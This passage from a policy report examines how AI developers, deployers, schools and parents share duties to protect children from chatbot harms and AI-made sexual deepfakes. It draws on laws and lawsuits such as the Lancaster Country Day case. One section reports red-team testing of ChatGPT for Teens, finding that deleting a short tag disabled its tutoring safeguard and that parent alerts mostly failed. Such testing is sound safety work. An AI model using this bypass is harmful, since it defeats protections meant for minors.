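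### When one company builds the model and another sells the product

Google both develops and deploys AI, but a homework app often runs on another company's model. The duties then have to be divided between the two companies, and regulating only the app company could lead the developer to put less effort into safety, as Laufer and colleagues found in their model of safety regulation.

| Duty | Developer | Deployer |
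|---|---|---|
| Separate switch and default | Lets the deployer leave out features it does not want | Builds the switch and keeps AI off for minors |
| Replies fitted to age | Tests the model with young users in mind and lets the deployer state an age group | Gets the year group from the school and passes on only that |
| Whole conversations | Supplies a tool that detects danger building up | Runs it, since the deployer usually holds the full history |
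| Crisis help | Trains the model to recognise a crisis | Shows verified local services and ends the harmful exchange |
| Notice | Warns deployers before replacing a model and keeps the old one available for a time | Tests the new model in its product, then warns schools |

A deployer that cannot get these things from a developer should choose another model. Small companies will find that easier to accept if the law imposes the same duties on their competitors.

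### What American law requires

California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Companies must have a procedure to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express thoughts of either to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that the chatbot is AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

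The law therefore covers the fifth duty and part of the third. Its rules for minors apply only if the company knows the user's age, the same condition that weakened COPPA. The law also exempts some tools used only for customer service, productivity or research, and Google will probably argue that a search engine is not a companion. Emma's family will have to show that AI Mode became a companion. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors from using companion chatbots foreseeably capable of certain harms. He feared that it could amount to a ban on minors' use.

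New York's law, in force since November 2025, protects users of all ages. Companies must have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and must remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a person. Washington and Oregon passed laws in 2026 that take effect in January 2027. Washington's law requires hourly reminders for minors and restricts techniques that play on a child's emotions to prolong use. Reminders are easy to provide and check, but they may do little to help a lonely child who already knows that the chatbot is a machine.

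Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would bar minors from AI companions and require chatbot companies to verify every user's age. Senator Jon Husted's CHAT Act would require companies to get a parent's consent before a minor uses a companion chatbot and to alert the parent if the child expresses suicidal thoughts. Under either bill, companies could no longer claim not to know a user's age, but they would have to check adults' ages too. Neither bill addresses companies that tie AI to something a school needs. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them by early January 2027.

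### The EU AI Act and England's standards

The EU's AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers, but it defines "deployer" more narrowly than Hilbert does. A company that sells a homework app under its own name is a provider, even if the model comes from someone else. The deployer is whoever uses the system in their work, usually the school.

The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. In education these include AI that decides admissions, marks pupils' work or watches for cheating in exams. The provider must assess the risks, including those to under-18s, write instructions, keep technical records and design the system so that a person can oversee and stop it. The school must follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system and report serious incidents. The maths tutor in Priya's hypothetical case would probably count as high-risk because its scores steer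 her learning. A chatbot that only makes flashcards probably would not, nor would most companion chatbots.

These duties are not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as education and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys. Some bans already apply to every company. Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has prohibited AI that exploits a person's age to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm, though a family would find that hard to prove against a chatbot that was merely agreeable.

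The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. It places the duty at the image tool, the control point that mattered in Almendralejo, so it does not depend on a girl discovering the picture and asking for its removal. An anonymous developer outside Europe may still ignore it.

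England's safety standards for generative AI products are the rules that best fit school chatbots, but they do not legally bind the companies. The Department for Education published them in January 2025 and expanded them a year later. A product should filter harmful content throughout a conversation, adjust the filter to the pupil's age, direct a pupil in distress to support and alert school staff when a pupil discloses something worrying. The supplier should test new versions before releasing them. The additions cover emotional dependence, manipulation and AI that does a pupil's thinking for them, so a product that completed all 180 assignments it was given would be unlikely to meet them.

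The department cannot fine suppliers for ignoring these standards, so the standards work mainly when a school asks for proof of compliance before it buys. A feature added under an existing contract, as Gemini in Classroom was in August, can miss that check.

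## Duties of schools

A school decides which AI tools pupils can use through their school accounts. Its staff see pupils most weekdays, so they may learn before any parent does of a harm that began at home. The school's duties, in order, are to vet a tool, configure it, teach people about it, respond to reports of harm, and support any pupil who was harmed.

### Vetting a tool

Districts usually check a product's price, privacy terms and fit with lessons. With an AI tool, they also need to ask about evening use. If pupils can use a chatbot at nine at night, the supplier should explain who, if anyone, sees a worrying message sent then. The supplier should also name the underlying model and show how the product answered test questions written the way children write.

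The supplier's finances matter too. In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district launched Ed, a chatbot meant to give each pupil personal guidance on schoolwork. AllHere, the start-up that built it, lost most of its staff within about three months, and the district switched the chatbot off after paying the company roughly $3 million. Federal prosecutors later charged AllHere's founder with defrauding investors. A former employee also alleged that the system handled pupils' data in ways that broke the district's own rules. Los Angeles is the second-largest district in the United States and has its own lawyers and technology staff, so a district of 900 pupils is unlikely to do better alone.

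School districts can share the work of vetting AI products. Many American districts already use a standard privacy agreement from the Student Data Privacy Consortium, and one district can adopt terms that another has negotiated. That agreement covers what a company does with data but not what its chatbot tells students. A state education department could test chatbots' responses once and publish the results for every district.

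### Configuring it, or blocking it

The best way to check a district's settings is to log in as a pupil in each age group, on a school laptop, from somebody's home, because the administrator's screen can be misleading. In the North Carolina case, Emma's school had blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT, but she still reached a chatbot through Search. Staff should repeat the check each term and whenever a supplier announces a change, and keep a dated note of every setting and the reason for it. A feature that nobody has examined should stay off, although under Google's terms for schools this has drawbacks for Search.

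Some districts have blocked AI more broadly. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York City followed in January 2023. Four months later New York's schools chancellor, David Banks, reversed the ban and blamed it on "knee-jerk fear". Los Angeles later commissioned the chatbot Ed, but by November 2026 it had restricted pupils' use of AI again.

Blocking a tool that nobody has had time to vet is sensible and inexpensive. However, a block works only on the school's devices and network, and Common Sense Media found that most teenagers who encounter one switch to a personal device. A district that blocks a chatbot should therefore tell parents about the block and that their children might now use the chatbot at home.

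### Teaching staff, pupils and parents

THE Journal's *Survey* (2025) reports that 40% of schools and districts had an AI policy in 2025, up from 20% a year earlier. Teacher training has grown more slowly. In an EdWeek Research Center survey of 693 educators in autumn 2025, half of the teachers had attended at least one session on AI, up from 42% the year before (Langreo, 2025, *Teacher AI Training Is Rising Fast*). A single session on using AI to plan lessons would count, so the figure is weak evidence that teachers would know how to respond to a sexualised deepfake.

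The same centre surveyed more than 1,100 teachers, principals and district leaders about deepfakes in September 2024. Education Week (2024) reports that over half had received no training or thought their training was poor. *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* (Banerji, 2026) reports new data from the centre showing that many educators still know little about the risk.

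Staff are also less likely than pupils to hear about deepfakes. According to EdCal's *Survey* (2025), 40% of students but only 29% of teachers knew of a deepfake of somebody connected with their school in the past school year. The two groups may not have come from the same schools, but the gap suggests that pupils often know first. Pupils therefore need to know which adult to tell, and that adult needs to know what to do next. The school-law firm AALRR warns that districts may not realise they should report such images to the police. Matthew Faranda-Diedrich, a lawyer for parents in two Pennsylvania cases, says that most schools refuse when he presses them to train staff in reporting abuse.

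Schools face a harder decision about whether to teach pupils about "nudify" apps, because a warning may also advertise them. Riana Pfefferkorn, who studies AI-generated abuse images at Stanford, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Radnor and Council Rock students made AI deepfakes of classmates*, 2026) that pupils might "make a beeline" for the apps. But she thinks publicity about sexualised images made with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, may have made teaching the better choice. A school can explain the harm and the law without naming any app.

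Parents need the same lesson. 404 Media's *How Deepfakes Tore a High School Apart* quotes messages from a freshman at Radnor High School, near Philadelphia, whose parents had taken his phone away because of an app. He told his friends he had admitted only to the money. His parents had used their strongest control, apparently without knowing what the app did.

### Lancaster Country Day School

In 2023 and 2024, two 14-year-old boys at Lancaster Country Day School, a private school in Pennsylvania, used AI to make about 350 sexualised deepfakes of at least 59 girls under 18. *Two private school boys get probation for using AI* (Scolforo, 2026) reports that they took the girls' faces from school photos, yearbooks, social media and video calls.

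In November 2023, Lancaster Country Day School received an anonymous tip that a student was making nude images of classmates with AI. The tip came through Safe2Say Something, a tip line that the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office runs for schools. The school's response is in dispute. Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026) summarises a court complaint in which families allege that the school interviewed the accused boy, who denied it. They say the school did not question other students, examine any devices, warn parents, or report the matter to the police or ChildLine, the state's child abuse hotline.

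The families say the boys kept making images until at least May 2024. On 29 May a parent went to the police, who seized a phone under a search warrant that summer. The head of the school told officers about the earlier tip and the boy's denial, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2024). According to the Latin Times, which cites the local newspaper, the school emailed parents in June that it had dropped its 2023 inquiry because it could not authenticate the report. Police first found images of 22 students, and by November the count had reached 46.

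Dozens of students walked out of class that month, and the school's leaders left. In December 2024 prosecutors charged each boy with 59 counts of sexual abuse of children, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Two Lancaster students were charged with 59 counts of sexual abuse* (2024). In March 2026 the boys admitted making the images, and a judge gave them each probation and 60 hours of community service and ordered them to pay restitution. One victim told the judge that she had needed trauma therapy "to even walk around my neighborhood".

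Prosecutors did not charge the school. In June 2026, *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students* (Varona, 2026) reported that families had sued the school in federal court. Thirteen former and current victims and 18 parents claim negligence, emotional distress and sex discrimination. They are also suing the two boys, the boys' parents, and up to ten AI companies whose names they don't yet know. They want damages and a court order requiring the school to adopt reporting rules and train its staff.

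### The school's defence

The school asked the court in July to dismiss the case. According to WHP 580's *School Seeks Dismissal of AI Deepfake Lawsuit* (2026), the school argues that it broke no legal duty because the tip had gone to the Attorney General's office, which is itself law enforcement. That office could have investigated or called the local police but did neither. The school also says it did its own investigation and sent the office its findings in December 2023.

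This may succeed as a legal argument, because it is odd to penalise someone for not telling the authorities what they already know. If the school did send its findings, the complaint is also incomplete in describing the school as silent, and the court will need to see exactly what the school sent. A report that a boy had denied everything would have given the office little reason to act.

The defence is much weaker as an account of who should have acted. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General says the tip line took more than 32,000 reports in the 2024–25 school year, or nearly 90 a day. An office with that many tips depends on schools to identify the serious ones. Each side had a copy of the warning and could assume the other was dealing with it. The failure to authenticate the tip is not much of an excuse either, because a school that cannot test a serious allegation has all the more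 reason to pass it on. The school could not search the boy's phone, but the police could, and they did so six months later.

Knowing how many of the 350 images the boys made after the tip would help to measure the harm from the delay, but the public accounts do not include that number.

The families filed a second amended complaint on 23 November 2026. An amended complaint normally replaces the earlier one, so the school will probably have to renew its request. No ruling on dismissal has been reported, and no court has tested the families' claims about the school.

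### The suit against Davis School District

On 22 October 2026 two former students of Syracuse High School in Utah sued Davis School District, four administrators and several former students. KSL's *Former Syracuse students sue school district over alleged sexual harassment* reports their claims that boys at the school shared nude images of girls in a private Snapchat group and that social media accounts showed girls' faces superimposed on nude bodies. The images were partly real, and the reports do not describe any use of AI, but the school's duties after someone reports a picture are the same however a pupil made it.

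The women, now 20, say they reported the images from the autumn of 2023, and that the school disciplined no one and didn't help them. One of them brought a picture of the chat, with screen names, to the front office, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *In a Utah high school, boys shared nude and fake photos* (2026). Her report was therefore far easier to check than the anonymous tip in Lancaster. She alleges that the principal told her and her parents not to "ruin these boys' lives". The Lancaster families allege that an administrator there said "boys will be boys". The women also say that administrators steered complaints into an unofficial online form, and that the district ignored its written policies on cyberbullying and harassment. These are allegations in a new case.

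Banerji (2026), in *Deepfakes Are Supercharging Cyberbullying. How Should Schools Respond?*, reports that schools need to amend their cyberbullying rules to cover deepfakes, and the Center for Democracy and Technology has written a model policy that districts can copy. But the Utah district already had rules, so if the allegations there are true, better policies would not have helped much. Someone outside the principal's office needs to receive a copy of each report, because otherwise a principal who wants to avoid trouble can suppress it.

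### Responding to a report

The first day matters most because a pupil can delete an image in seconds. In March 2025, boys at a middle school in Council Rock, a district north of Philadelphia, told the principal about naked images of classmates. Parents told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he met the accused boy and the boy's father, and that the school called the police five days later. The police then used a subpoena, which schools cannot issue, to get records from Snapchat, and found a second boy and 11 victims in all. The parents fear the delay gave boys time to destroy evidence.

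A school should call the police and the child protection authorities on the day it hears of an AI-generated sexual image of a student, and tell the victims' parents the same day. Staff should write down who saw what and on which app, without copying or forwarding the image, which can itself be a crime. Prompt reporting makes it more likely that investigators can establish what happened, but doesn't guarantee it. In Radnor, where girls heard in December 2025 that a classmate had made sexual videos of them, the district says it made those calls the same day. Police still told parents that the app was gone from the boy's phone, and nobody outside the group of boys appears to have seen the videos.

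A common reason schools fail to act on the day a student reports AI-made images is that staff don't believe the student. At a Louisiana school, a 13-year-old girl reported AI-made nude images of herself, and the principal later explained his doubts by saying "Kids lie a lot". According to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2025), a boy showed the images to a friend on the school bus that afternoon. A fight followed, and the school expelled the girl.

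Some tips are false, and automatically calling the police can put an innocent 14-year-old through a frightening week. It can also lead to a criminal charge for something a child foolishly thought was a joke. These are good reasons for police and courts to treat children differently from adults, but they do not make a head teacher better at investigating than the police.

### Supporting the pupil harmed

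Schools seem more willing to punish students who share deepfakes than to help the victims. In survey research cited by 404 Media, 71% of teachers said students caught sharing deepfakes faced the police, expulsion or more than three days' suspension. Parents in Radnor and Council Rock said schools told their daughters they could use a quiet room or leave lessons early to avoid the boys. The Radnor district says it also offered a counsellor and a social worker. The parents' lawyer in Council Rock says the district agreed to transfer two boys whom a juvenile court had found responsible only after receiving demand letters.

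If the girl has to leave class early, she misses lesson time because of what somebody else did. Moving the accused boy is also difficult because the school may not punish him before any finding, and federal rules require schools to avoid unreasonable burdens on either pupil. A change to his timetable is usually a modest burden, though. After a finding against him, he should be the one who moves.

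The girl also needs one named adult who knows the facts, so that she doesn't have to keep explaining what happened. That adult can arrange extra time for schoolwork, tell her what the school has done, and help her family ask platforms to remove copies. Radnor's message to families described images of students that "move and dance" and said there was no evidence of anything inappropriate. A week later, the police announced a harassment charge in an investigation into sexualised images. Privacy law limits what a district can say about a child, but it does not require the district to give families a reassuring account.

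### Where an American school's legal duty stops

Title IX, a federal law, prohibits sex discrimination in education programs that receive federal money. In *Davis v. Monroe County Board of Education* (1999), which is unrelated to the Utah district, the Supreme Court allowed the family of a fifth-grade girl in Georgia to seek damages over months of harassment by a classmate, but it set demanding conditions. The school must know of the harassment and have substantial control over both the harasser and the context. The harassment must be so severe, pervasive and objectively offensive that it deprives the victim of access to education. The school must also respond with deliberate indifference, meaning that its response is clearly unreasonable given what it knows, and not merely clumsy.

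The condition about context is why schools so often say "off campus", since they have no control over a bedroom or a Discord chat. But once pupils pass the image round at lunch or taunt the girl in a corridor, the harassment is happening where the school is in charge. A mother in Radnor said that at school her daughter "could not walk around without crying and feeling ashamed". In 2019 the federal appeals court that covers Utah held, in *Farmer v. Kansas State University*, that students can sue if a school's inaction left them vulnerable to more harassment, even if none followed.

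The Department of Education enforces Title IX through rules it issued in 2020. A broader version from 2024 would have required schools to address a hostile environment at school even when some of the conduct that caused it happened elsewhere, but a federal court struck it down in January 2025. The 2020 rules keep the control test from *Davis* but are stricter in one way, because a report to any employee of a primary or secondary school counts as notice. The school must then offer the pupil support, even without a formal complaint. It has to investigate only after a formal complaint, which the family or the school's own Title IX coordinator can sign. Radnor's parents say the district told them to file their own. The district could lawfully wait for them to do so, but its coordinator could have signed a complaint that week.

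Title IX does not apply to a private school that takes no federal money. The Lancaster families argue that the school's discounted internet access and pandemic loan count as federal money. If the court finds that neither does, their Title IX claim fails regardless of what the school did.

Free speech law limits what public schools may punish. In *Mahanoy Area School District v. B.L.* (2021), the Supreme Court sided with a girl whose school had disciplined her over a rude weekend Snapchat message. According to Education Week's summary, schools can still punish off-campus bullying or threats against particular people, but they do not stand in for parents over most of what pupils say elsewhere. A public school can therefore very probably discipline a boy for making a sexualised deepfake of a classmate at home, but the ruling does not require it to. The ruling doesn't restrict private schools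 such as Lancaster Country Day.

The limit also protects pupils. The Miami Herald reports a lawsuit by the parents of an Arizona student whose school suspended him for a joke about a shooting. He had typed it at home on a school laptop, beside his mother, and deleted it without sending it, but monitoring software had recorded the keystrokes.

Every state requires certain professionals, including teachers, to report suspected child abuse wherever it happened, but the duty covers only what the state defines as abuse. Prosecutors in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, cited a loophole when they declined to charge the school. Downard (2025), in *Pa. bill closing ‘gap’ for AI-generated child sexual abuse materials*, explains that the proposed change would cover images made by another minor. Altoona Mirror's *Pennsylvania law expands protections against AI abuse, hazing* (2026) reports that Governor Josh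 Shapiro signed the change in late October. It takes effect after 90 days, in about late January 2027, according to WHP 580's *New Law Tightens Reporting Rules After AI Child Porn Cases* (2026). In Pennsylvania House Democrats' *Bill protecting children from online victimization unanimously passes PA House*, the bill's sponsors said it would bind all mandated reporters, including doctors and social workers as well as teachers.

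Families can also sue for negligence under state law, although many states shield public schools from such claims. In August 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts let a mother's case over her daughter's suicide go to trial. He found that a public school owes a duty of care to "a student at foreseeable risk of suicide" (Cammalleri, 2026, *Judge allows wrongful death lawsuit over Northampton High bullying*). He added that a jury could find that the school had used the label "peer-on-peer conflict" as an "escape mechanism" to avoid a bullying investigation. The alleged bullying began in the summer before the girl started at the school. The case did not involve AI, but schools can use the label "off campus" in the same way.

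### England's wider duty

English schools must have regard to *Keeping Children Safe in Education*, the government's statutory guidance on safeguarding, which means protecting children from abuse and neglect. Under this guidance, staff must act on concerns about children abusing one another, whether inside school, outside it or online. Every school has a designated safeguarding lead, a senior member of staff who decides whether to involve the council's children's services or the police. A teacher who hears about an image that a boy made at home tells the lead the same day, without first having to decide whether the school controlled the context.

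Separate government advice tells staff not to view, copy or share nude images, including AI-made ones. Heads of state schools also have a statutory power to discipline pupils, within reason, for conduct off the premises.

English schools must notice, record and pass on concerns, so the duty does not make them answerable for everything that happens to a child at home. The duty is weak because families cannot easily enforce it. Inspectors can mark a school down, but a breach of the guidance does not by itself entitle a family to compensation. The safeguarding lead also has to be available only in school hours, which leaves nights uncovered, as they are in America. Still, an American state could copy the useful part at little cost by requiring each school to have a named lead and to refer concerns wherever they began.

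### Money, staff and authority

Schools can fairly object that they have too little money, too few staff and too little legal power to do all this. The survey in THE Journal found that 34% of schools and districts with Title I status (federal aid for serving many poor pupils) had AI policies, compared with 46% of those without it. Among rural schools and districts, the figure was only 31%. This pattern fits a shortage of money and staff, though it doesn't prove one. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hand in hand* reports that people find AI training helpful but that it has not kept pace with the spread of AI.

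The objection defeats some duties and barely touches others.

| Duty | What a poor or small district can leave to others | What it must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Vet | Testing the model, which a state or group of districts can do once for all | Refuse pupil accounts on a tool that nobody has checked |
| Configure | Building the switches, which only the company can do | Log in as a pupil, and turn off what it did not choose |
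| Teach | Writing policies and lessons from scratch | Make sure that every employee and pupil knows whom to tell |
| Respond | Investigating a crime or searching private phones | Call the authorities and the parents the same day |
| Support | Long-term therapy | Keep the pupils apart, and give the victim a named adult |

Most of the duties in the right-hand column require staff time but no new salaries, and the one in the fourth row requires the least. A school can call someone who has authority over a boy's phone even if it has none itself. The counsellor's time is the most expensive item, and a district with one counsellor for several schools will provide poor counselling even if the duty is clear. If a legislature wants more than a named adult and a separate timetable, it has to pay for the counsellor or charge the cost to the companies whose products made the image.

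## What can fairly be asked of families

American pupils spend about seven hours a day at school for about 180 days a year, which leaves more than three-quarters of their waking time to their families. This is a strong case for giving parents the main duty to protect children from AI in the evening, but it assumes that parents know what their children are using and can control it.

### The case for parental responsibility

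Parents know things that no company can learn from a chat log, such as whether a child is sleeping badly or has stopped seeing her best friend. They can also act immediately. On 17 March, Emma's father could reach her, while Google and the school could not. A parent can take a phone away at ten at night without a policy or a hearing, while a company can only close an account, which a teenager can replace in a minute.

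Parents also have a right to direct their children's upbringing. In *Troxel v. Granville* (2000), four justices of the US Supreme Court called this perhaps the oldest basic liberty the Court protects. The right limits what public schools and legislatures may decide in parents' place, but it does not bind private companies. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the United States has signed but not ratified, gives parents the primary responsibility for raising a child and requires governments to help them.

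Parents use this authority in different ways. *What parents say about their teen’s AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports an autumn 2025 survey of 1,458 American parents of 13- to 17-year-olds and the teenagers themselves. Only 18% of the parents would be comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support from a chatbot, compared with three in ten in lower-income households. Some of those parents may be unable to afford a therapist. A company would overrule them if it barred all minors from such conversations, and would overrule most other parents if it allowed the conversations for everyone.

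This is a good reason to let parents decide, but a weaker reason to leave children's protection to them, because parents can decide only about things they know of and can change.

### What parents know

In the same survey, 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, but only 51% of parents said their teenager did. About three in ten parents were unsure and 18% said no. Since roughly 36% of teenagers did not report using chatbots, the gap may come mostly from parents who were unsure rather than parents who wrongly said no.

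The chatbot uses that parents like least are also hard to notice, and a parent may see only the homework, as in Adam Raine's case. *Pew Finds Most U.S. Teens Use AI Chatbots, Often for Schoolwork*, Particle.news' summary of the survey, reports that 54% of teenagers used chatbots for schoolwork, 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

The most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, but the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* reports that 36% of 9-year-olds in a survey of 1,211 young Americans had used one. Controls designed for teenagers don't cover these children, because a 9-year-old can get an ordinary account only by giving a false age.

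Parents cannot count on hearing about a problem, although surveys suggest that many children are willing to tell them. In early 2025, the Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit whose members include large internet companies, surveyed 1,000 parents and 1,000 children aged 10 to 17. *Parental Controls for Online Safety are Underutilized, New Study Finds* (2025) reports that 89% of the children said they would feel comfortable telling their parents if something online made them feel unsafe. *Google survey finds UK teens use AI weekly, still trust parents* (Rojas, 2026) describes a Google survey of more than 6,000 British teenagers, which likewise found that they rely heavily on their parents when something goes wrong.

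Children's reports of what they actually did are less encouraging. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March. Of those who had used chatbots, 17% said one had shown or told them something that was not OK or not meant for their age. In that group, 33% told a trusted adult and 53% did not. These percentages are rough because the group had only about 140 children, but 33% is still far below 89%. Some children may have thought the incident too minor to mention, and others may have feared losing the chatbot.

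Parents could make these conversations easier by starting them. In the Common Sense Media survey, 44% of the children said no parent had talked to them about using AI safely. Roughly four in ten parents told McClain and colleagues that they had never discussed chatbots with their teenager.

### How many parents use controls

FOSI found that 51% of parents used parental controls on tablets, 47% on smartphones and 43% on laptops. Parents who reported less screen time for their children were more likely to use controls. The controls may reduce screen time, or parents who set limits anyway may also install controls.

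FOSI's chief executive, Stephen Balkam, told Fortune (2025) that in an earlier survey many parents admitted asking their children to help set up parental controls. A child who sets up his own restrictions is likely to know what they don't block.

These figures cover devices, but chatbots also have their own controls. The controls that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in September 2025, after the Raines sued, work only once a parent and teenager have linked their accounts. In August 2026, Torney and Radesky wrote in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that outsiders did not know how many families had linked accounts. They also wrote that parental controls on social media had failed to help most families because people do not understand or adopt them.

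### What happened when testers used them

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a stricter version of ChatGPT on 18 August. Users get this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. Parents with linked accounts can block ChatGPT at certain hours and set "Study Hours", when new chats begin in a tutoring mode. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, teenagers cannot change their parents' settings, and parents get a notice if somebody removes the link.

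The Youth AI Safety Institute, which also tested Google Search, ran more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT, about half before this launch and half after. The table compares the results, published in *ChatGPT for Teens*, with what a parent might expect.

| What a parent might expect | What the testers found |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT refuses explicit sexual role-play with a teenager | It did |
| A teenager who gave an adult's age still gets the teen version | Accounts registered to adults never switched, even when the tester claimed to be 13 |
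| During Study Hours, ChatGPT tutors and does not simply give answers | Deleting a short tag from the message turned tutoring off, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment |
| A parent hears quickly if a teenager discusses suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder | No alert came from more than a dozen new linked accounts, in conversations of up to an hour |

The alerts sometimes worked. Two older test accounts, on which testers had discussed such subjects for weeks, produced four alerts between them. Two came within an hour of the first serious message, one after three hours and one after three days. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

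OpenAI disputes the result. It says linking accounts can take hours and most of the testing may have ended before the controls were active, according to a Reuters report in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The institute replied that some of its accounts had passed the three-hour mark and still produced no timely alert. The delay can explain some of the missing alerts but not all of them. It also matters because a parent who links the accounts in the middle of a crisis may assume the alerts are already on.

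It is not enough for a parent to learn one product's controls, because each new chatbot has its own, and a teenager who dislikes the limits on one can switch to another. Common Sense Media (2026) tested Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, and found that it was poor at identifying users under 18.

### Limits on what parents can do

Parents cannot configure an account that belongs to a school district, and they often cannot keep their child off it. Claims Journal reports that one of the mothers suing Google in Texas had tried to keep her son away from screens but eventually bought a Chromebook so that he could do his homework online. If she turns off the internet at eight, he can't do that homework later in the evening.

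In the survey by McClain and colleagues, 56% of parents in higher-income households had talked with their teenager about chatbots, compared with 43% in households earning under $30,000. Grimes and colleagues report that Canadian children's digital skills largely follow their parents', and that access to training varies widely with income and race. A duty that depends on parents' technical skill therefore gives the least protection to children whose parents have had the least help. It also takes a great deal of time in total, as the example of an hour a month for every family showed.

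One of the invented characters in the ChatGPT teen safety test was a 14-year-old living with an abusive father. If the alerts had worked as OpenAI describes them, the warning would have gone to the father. OpenAI told Tech Times UK that it checks a parent's identity to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong adult (*ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026). That check is sensible, though OpenAI cannot tell from it whether the right parent is dangerous. Most families should still have alerts, but a teenager in a home like this one needs crisis help in the chat itself and an adult outside the family to turn to.

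### Privacy and trust

Even a parent with the time and skill to read every message has reasons not to. According to OpenAI figures reported by Geo News, teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch. Most parents who read everything would find a lot of homework and a few things their child wanted to keep private. But a short conversation can still be dangerous, so low use does not mean that a teenager is safe.

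In 2018, Arup Kumar Ghosh, Pamela Wisniewski and colleagues analysed 736 reviews of parental control apps written by children. Of these, 76% gave the app one star, and many complained that it invaded the child's privacy and damaged their relationship with their parents. Angry users are more likely to write reviews, so the 76% overstates how common such dissatisfaction is.

Evidence also suggests that monitoring children is a poor way to learn about their lives. In a 2000 study of 703 Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents, the psychologists Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr found that parents learned mainly from what their children chose to tell them, and much less from rules and surveillance. The study cannot show that talking prevents trouble, because teenagers with nothing to hide probably talk more. But it gives parents a practical reason, besides the child's claim to privacy, to protect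 the child's willingness to talk.

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child advises that parents' monitoring should be proportionate and suit the child's growing capacities. It warns that monitoring can stop a child from contacting a helpline or looking up a sensitive subject. On this view, sitting beside a 9-year-old while she uses a chatbot is ordinary care, but secretly reading a 16-year-old's conversations about his sexuality is very hard to justify unless there are signs of serious danger. An alert that notifies his parents only of that danger, without a transcript, would serve him much better if it works.

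### When a child harms somebody else

Parents may leave a teenage boy unsupervised out of respect for his privacy, but if he uses AI to put a girl's face on a nude body, her parents will ask why nobody was watching him.

American courts do not generally make parents pay for a child's wrongdoing just because they are the child's parents. Parents are liable for their own negligence if they knew or should have known that they needed to control the child and had the chance to. In 2011 a 13-year-old boy in Georgia helped make a fake and insulting Facebook page in a classmate's name. His school told his parents, who punished him but did not make him take the page down, and it stayed up for another 11 months. In *Boston v. Athearn* (2014), a state appeals court held that a jury could find the parents negligent for what they failed to do after the school told them.

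Germany's highest civil court set a similar limit in 2012, when record companies sued the parents of a 13-year-old who had shared more than 1,000 songs online. It held that because the boy normally followed basic rules, his parents had done enough by telling him that illegal file-sharing was forbidden. They did not have to inspect his computer unless they had a specific sign that he was breaking that rule.

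Some rules make parents pay even when they were not at fault. French parents are generally liable for harm their minor children cause, even if they supervised carefully. Nearly every American state makes parents pay for some deliberate harm by a minor, usually up to a fixed limit. These rules help victims, since few 14-year-olds have money, but a large bill could ruin a poor family that had no warning. A reasonable compromise is to make parents pay up to a modest limit regardless of fault, and more than that only if they were negligent.

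In cases of sexualised deepfakes, what can fairly be asked of parents will usually depend on what counted as a warning. Suppose a father sees a $10 charge from an app he doesn't recognise. He should ask his son what it does, but he has not been negligent if the boy tells a convincing lie. If the school then tells him that his son has made nude images of classmates, he has to take the phone away that day and stop the boy from using the app on other devices. He should not wipe the phone, because that could destroy evidence the girls need. He will probably want a lawyer before he hands it to the police, since it may help them charge his son, but he can lock it in a drawer until he finds one. The families in the Lancaster case are also suing the boys' parents, and a central issue is likely to be what those parents knew and when.

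The Georgia parents could have had one page removed, but the father in this example cannot take back images his son has already sent. He can still make his son list everyone who received them, which perhaps no one else can do.

### Reasonable duties and what families need first

Parents can fairly be expected to talk with their child about AI, to act on a warning, and to secure the devices they own.

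The talk should cover what the child uses chatbots for, including private worries, and whom to tell if a chatbot writes something frightening. That person could be an aunt or a school counsellor. A child who expects to lose her phone for telling will probably tell nobody. The school has to act first, because Emma's parents could not have asked her about AI Mode if they had never heard of it. It has to send every family a short list, in a language they read, of the AI features that work on its accounts and at what hours, and a new list when a feature changes.

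Acting on a warning means speaking to the child the same day, staying with her if her life may be in danger, and calling a doctor or a crisis service. To do this, parents need to know what kind of danger it is, when it arose and whom to call. The ChatGPT alerts that reached testers did not give the time of the conversation, so a parent could not have known whether it had happened ten minutes or two days earlier.

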